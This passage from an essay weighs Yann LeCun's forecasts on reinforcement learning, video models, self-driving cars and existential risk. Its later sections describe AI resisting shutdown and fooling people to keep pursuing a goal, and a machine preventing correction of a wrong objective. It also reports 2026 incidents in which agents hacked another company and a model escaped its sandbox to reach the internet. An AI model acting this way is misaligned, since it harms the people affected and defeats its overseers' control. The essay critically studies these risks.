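where $p_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that attempt at problem $x$, and $b$ is the average reward over the attempts. Suppose 4 attempts out of 16 are right. Then $b$ is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of $+0.75$ and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets $-0.25$ and becomes less likely. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

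The Chinese company DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model without first training it on worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it reported that the model's accuracy on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The reinforcement learning more than quadrupled the score, though by the company's later figures it was as small a part of the training as the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, taking roughly 4% as many processor hours as training the base model. Other companies then spent far more on reinforcement learning. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining.

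LeCun was right that self-supervised training should come before training with reward. Reward can only strengthen correct answers that a model already produces some of the time, and self-supervised training on text gets it to that point. But he underestimated how much reward could then add. His doubts apply better to questions that no program can grade. For those, he told Manyika, a system usually needs people to say which answers were good, and experts can't cover an endless supply of questions. A model that seemed brilliant, he said, "suddenly looks totally stupid" on a question that nobody had prepared it for.

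### Generative training on images and video

LeCun called training image networks by reconstruction a "complete failure", but that was already wrong when he said it. Ten months earlier, Kaiming He and colleagues at LeCun's laboratory had published *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). They hid three quarters of the patches in each image and trained a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. After further training with labels, their largest network correctly classified 87.8% of ImageNet's test images, a record for systems trained only on ImageNet data.

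The complaint had some merit, however. When researchers freeze a masked autoencoder and train only a simple classifier on its output, the classifier is less accurate than one trained on the output of a comparable JEPA. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), from a group at Meta that included LeCun, reports 79.3% accuracy for a JEPA and 77.2% for a masked autoencoder of the same size, which had made five times as many passes through the images. The JEPA was more efficient, though the masked autoencoder also worked.

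Ray's introduction applies the phrase to predicting the next frame of a video. In the transcript, LeCun uses it about images, but then explains it by how hard it is to assign probabilities to all possible video frames, so Ray's slip is understandable. The link to video also matches LeCun's experience, since he told Gamble that he had spent ten years "essentially failing" because he was trying to predict video pixel by pixel.

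Video generators have since become very good. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces worlds that users can move through in real time, and Gamble describes how the robot maker 1X trains a model on video and uses a second model to turn its predictions into robot movements. Generators get around LeCun's objection that nobody can predict every leaf, because they only have to produce one plausible set of leaves. A diffusion model, for example, learns to remove a little noise at a time, so it can start from pure noise and end with a plausible image. LeCun explained this method to Manyika himself, and his verdict on cutting video into tokens and predicting the next frames had softened to "it doesn't work that well". It is still unclear whether generated video is a good basis for planning. The Cosmos planner's poor results against V-JEPA 2 support LeCun, but they come from one planner on one set of tasks.

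### Driverless cars

Ray pressed LeCun on whether the industry would care that its systems lacked common sense. Ray said people were spending a lot of money on cars that could spot a pedestrian, and might be content to keep improving their simulations. LeCun conceded that even level-five cars, which can drive anywhere a person can, were "entirely possible" without common sense, but said companies would have to "engineer the hell out of it".

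LeCun described a company that builds a car that can drive itself for a few minutes, plots how much it improves each time the training data doubles, and realizes that it will never cover all the rare situations on the road, so its engineers write special rules for them. He thought this approach would win in the short term and might become reliable enough to deploy, with "some level of brittleness". He expected systems that had learned how the world works to replace it eventually, as deep learning had replaced hand-designed image recognition, though perhaps after investors had run out of patience. General Motors did stop funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024.

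LeCun named Waymo and Cruise as examples, and Waymo is the best test of his forecast. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. LeCun had said a car must cause a fatal accident less than once in 200 million kilometres. Waymo's analysis covers about 435 million kilometres. Cars at LeCun's limit would cause only about two fatal accidents over that distance, so it's too early to judge Waymo's cars by deaths.

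The brittleness LeCun predicted also appeared. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. It kept running on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. A closed road blocked by police is very much the kind of case LeCun meant. This may be his best forecast in the interview, although Waymo now relies more on large learned models, so its success isn't due purely to hand-written rules.

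In Seoul LeCun stressed that there were still no level-five self-driving cars, though he said any teenager can learn to drive "in a few hours of practice". Many American states require about 50 hours. He had conceded in 2022 that engineers might build level-five cars without giving them common sense, so their absence doesn't show that common sense is necessary.

Ray's introduction cites the British start-up Wayve as a firm that expected to learn everything from data. LeCun had instead grouped Wayve with Waymo and Cruise, as firms that engineer special cases. Ray misreported LeCun but described Wayve correctly, since the company is known for training a single network to drive from end to end.

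### Schmidhuber and Marcus

LeCun also told Ray that he didn't take Schmidhuber's criticism seriously. Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, had commented on the position paper online and argued that he himself had published its main ideas decades earlier. LeCun called this "flag-planting". He said that having an idea is different from getting it to work on a toy problem, then on a real one, and then explaining why it works. He accused Schmidhuber of wanting all the credit to go to whoever had the idea first.

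"In no universe is this true," Schmidhuber wrote in a reply that Ray inserted below. His rule was that inventors get credit for inventing a method and popularisers for popularising it. LeCun had also said that he claimed no priority on "most of" the paper. Schmidhuber pointed out that the paper still listed its main original contributions, and he named several of his own papers that he said contained most of them. LeCun was more willing to credit rocket engineers, to whom he traced his planning method, and he joked that "another Schmidhuber" would name them as the real inventors of backpropagation. LeCun had caricatured Schmidhuber's rule, but the two do disagree about how much an untested idea is worth, though settling that would not show whether the design will work.

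LeCun was plainly wrong when he said that Marcus had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on it. Marcus sent Ray a list of five peer-reviewed articles, two of them in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and Ray printed the list under the remark. In a later interview with Marcus, Ray apologised and agreed that he should have checked the claim. Marcus said that LeCun had never apologised publicly.

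Marcus's larger complaint was that LeCun now accepted criticisms he had once dismissed. In 2018 LeCun had called Marcus's long critique of deep learning "mostly wrong". Now both men thought that scaling wasn't enough, that reinforcement learning was only a small part of learning, and that machines needed models of how the world works. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore challenge Marcus's views as much as LeCun's.

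They still disagreed about symbols. Marcus thought explicit rules and logic generalize better to situations unlike the training data, though he conceded nobody knew how to learn such rules. LeCun told Ray he didn't know how to put symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks, and hoped his planner would do the same job without it. The recent proofs give each view some support. Lean is a symbolic system of the sort Marcus values, but OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof before the Lean check began.

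Marcus and LeCun also disagreed about innate structure. Marcus wanted more of it, and said that LeCun wanted everything to be learned. He found it ironic that LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, works because it has a built-in assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. But LeCun did accept some innate structure. He told Ray that a learning system needs "the right prior, the right architecture, the right structure", and that a baby's wish to stand up is hardwired even though the baby has to learn how.

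## Why did LeCun dismiss existential risk, and did Ray's interviews test that view?

Ray's two 2022 interviews didn't test LeCun's view of existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, because neither man raised the subject. Ray's January 2023 report on ChatGPT doesn't mention it either. When Ray asked at the end of the September interview whether LeCun wanted to cover anything else, LeCun went back over planning, probability and generative models. Ray doesn't appear to have written a later ZDNet piece on LeCun and existential risk, so LeCun's statements about it come from other outlets.

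The timing probably explains the gap. The public argument about extinction took off in spring 2023, when Hinton left Google to speak freely about it and Bengio said he was worried too. Before that, the three laureates had kept up what VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* called a "united front of AI positivity".

### LeCun's argument

At a press event in Paris in June 2023, LeCun called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He told the BBC there that talk of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In October 2024, he told the Wall Street Journal the idea was "complete B.S."

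One of LeCun's reasons is that current AI isn't intelligent enough to be a threat. TechSpot reports that he told the Journal that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He had made essentially the same point to Ray in September 2022, when he said that machines didn't yet have as much common sense as a cat. In May 2024, after a researcher who was leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people, LeCun answered that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*.

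He also argues that nobody can make a machine safe before someone has designed it. In Paris he compared the demand to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. This argument also builds on what he told Ray, since it assumes that today's methods won't lead to human-level AI and that the design that will doesn't exist yet. He expected human-level AI to arrive gradually. In interviews that The Hub (2023) recorded before a public debate on existential risk in Toronto, he said that engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of a computer) where they could be turned off, and make them smarter step by step.

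LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate is independent of anything he told Ray about learning. In TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he said Hinton was wrong to expect that any more intelligent entity would want to take over. LeCun thinks evolution gave this desire to social species with hierarchies, such as humans, and that orangutans are intelligent without it. Orangutans are an imperfect example, because adult males fight each other over females. He had also cited orangutans in the September interview, but to argue that intelligence doesn't depend on social life.

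Finally, LeCun thinks that designers can build in objectives and guardrails that a machine can't disregard. This is the planner he described to Ray with constraints added. The machine still minimizes the total cost $C$ of the predicted states $s_t$, but now within limits:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_k(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for every } k \text{ and } t$$

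Each $G_k$ is a guardrail. For a robot arm, one might be the arm's speed near a person minus the highest speed allowed. The machine rejects any plan it predicts would break a guardrail, however well the plan would do the task. An ordinary language model has no such step. Training makes bad answers less likely, but nothing rules them out when the model writes. LeCun therefore told The Hub that such models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. The title slide of his Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), describes the alternative as "steerable and safe".

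LeCun told TIME that such a system would obey its guardrails "by construction", but that guarantee covers only the states the system predicts. If the world model wrongly predicts that a person will step aside, the plan passes every check and the arm hits them. LeCun told The Hub that this idea was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works". That is a poor basis for what he said a few sentences later, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

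LeCun also objects to the warnings themselves. In autumn 2023 he wrote to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research, Business Insider reported. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, had suggested that large companies were exaggerating the danger to squash open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak about the danger, which didn't fit that theory. A year later LeCun said that the main risk was control of AI by "a handful of companies", according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. Meta was then giving its models away, and he had admitted to TIME that working there influenced his opinion to some extent.

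In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun also said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction. He advised readers not to listen to the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in making their products sound powerful. But Hinton and Bengio don't run those companies, and a claim can be true even if it frightens people.

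### Power as a means to other goals

Bengio's main reply applies even to a machine with no desire to dominate. He told The Hub that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal, because a system that no longer exists can't achieve anything. Controlling its surroundings is useful for the same reason, and those surroundings include people, whom the system might need to please or fool. A machine with the temperament of an orangutan could still resist a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its work.

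The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this objection with LeCun in a 2019 Facebook discussion, using the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is dead. LeCun answered that the robot would have no interest in surviving once it had delivered the coffee, and that only someone very stupid would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His answer is reasonable for a task that ends, but less convincing for one that doesn't, such as running a business. People will want machines to pursue goals of that kind too, and LeCun's case then depends on the safeguards.

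Bengio and LeCun quarrelled in public, but they agreed on some points. Bengio told The Hub that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wasn't dangerous by itself. Business Insider quotes him saying that LeCun had accepted that human-level AI was plausible within "a few years to a few decades", a range that Bengio shared. Bengio concluded that there was too much uncertainty and too much at stake. He would have worried even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because decades of warnings about climate change had led to so little. LeCun's argument that current systems are weak and that nobody has designed a better one is therefore a reason to expect the danger later, but it doesn't rule the danger out.

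LeCun would leave it to engineers to make AI safe, as they did with turbojets. TIME's editors added a note to his answer saying that the trial and error behind safe air travel had killed thousands of passengers. Nobody would be left to learn from human extinction the way aircraft designers learned from crashes. LeCun's best response is that progress will be gradual, so small failures will come first and engineers will fix them. That is plausible, but it depends on companies stopping when the failures look serious.

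LeCun is confident they would. "And if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in Paris. His examples for The Hub were nuclear-powered cars and rockets, including Project Orion, a 1950s American plan to propel a spacecraft with nuclear explosions. Orion is an odd example for an opponent of regulation, because the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space was one of the main reasons the project ended.

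The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued on Bengio's side in Toronto, doubted that companies would hold back on their own. He told The Hub that companies that don't hand jobs and decisions to AI will lose to those that do, and that the same goes for armies and governments. People could lose control this way without any machine disobeying. LeCun didn't address that scenario in his own interview with The Hub. On deliberate misuse, he said that the good people are more numerous and better funded and will have more powerful AI.

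### The wrong objective

Bengio also told The Hub that it is very hard to ask a machine to do what people intend, because the objective they write down differs a little from what they meant and the machine can amplify the difference.

LeCun described a version of this problem to Ray in September 2022, saying that the cost functions people minimize in machine learning are "never the ones that we actually want to minimize". His example was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its trainers want as few mistakes as possible, but a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They therefore minimize the cross-entropy, the average of the same $-\ln p$ loss that trains language models.

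The two measures can disagree. Suppose that a program has to sort ten photographs into cats and dogs. One version gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it makes no mistakes, and its cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.51 \approx 0.67$. Another gives the right answer 0.99 on nine photographs and 0.4 on the tenth, which it gets wrong. Its cross-entropy is

$$\frac{9\,(-\ln 0.99) - \ln 0.4}{10} \approx \frac{0.09 + 0.92}{10} \approx 0.10$$

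Judged by cross-entropy, the version that makes a mistake is much better.

LeCun didn't connect this to safety, and for a classifier the substitution does little harm, because anyone can count the mistakes afterwards. Applying his remark to guardrails is a small inference. He wanted his planner to improve its actions by gradient descent, so its costs and guardrails would need a slope as well. "Don't hurt anyone" has no slope, so an engineer would have to replace it with a smooth measure, such as the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the planner would then search for plans that score well on that measure. A better planner would find more plans that score well and still hurt somebody. Some planners try out random actions instead and don't need a slope, but somebody still has to define harm in terms of the model's internal summary of the world.

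The intrinsic cost LeCun proposed is fixed, so it can't drift, but any mistake in it would also remain until an engineer noticed and corrected it. Bengio's two objections reinforce each other here, because a machine pursuing the wrong objective has a reason to prevent the correction.

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think, because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". Legislators have long practice at writing laws, but people still often find loopholes, and societies cope because courts can interpret the law and the police can usually catch those who break it. The comparison therefore works better for machines about as capable as people than for the superhuman ones that worry Hinton and Bengio.

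### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. He called them "totally preventable" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right about the sandboxes, but Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher that week named poor cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". In 2023 LeCun had counted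 on sandboxes to keep early systems safe while engineers improved them, so leaky sandboxes are a problem for his argument too.

His defence of the agents also comes close to Bengio's objection. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company. If the agents did exactly what they were asked, then the request didn't match what OpenAI wanted, and the agents could cause trouble without any desire for power.

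The incidents also weaken LeCun's claim that current systems are too limited to be dangerous. Agents that can break into another company's computers can plan in some useful sense, even if inefficiently and without the world model he wants. In Seoul in October, he said that current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity and only reproduces existing human knowledge, with his usual exceptions of mathematics and software (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). The software exception weakens his argument, because breaking out of a sandbox is a software problem.

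None of this comes close to showing that AI will cause extinction. To do that, a system would have to keep operating while people tried hard to stop it, and it would probably have to act in the physical world, where robots are still clumsy. OpenAI was able to stop its models, and it now trains its most capable ones without live internet access, which is the kind of fix LeCun expects from engineers. The pause also somewhat supports his belief that companies will stop when something looks unsafe, although OpenAI resumed after 11 days.

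No one can calculate the probability of extinction from such incidents either. Hinton has put it at 10–20% within three decades, according to The Conversation, which asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no. Bengio told CBS News (2026) in November that "we're racing towards huge dangers".

LeCun's own remarks from 2023 are harder for him to dismiss. He told The Hub that anyone who believed language models could reach human-level intelligence by scaling should consider them intrinsically unsafe. He wasn't worried because he didn't believe scaling would achieve that. In Seoul he gave a different reassurance, that fine-tuning can keep language models from giving dangerous answers. But fine-tuning is more training, and it doesn't provide the guarantee he had said such models lacked.
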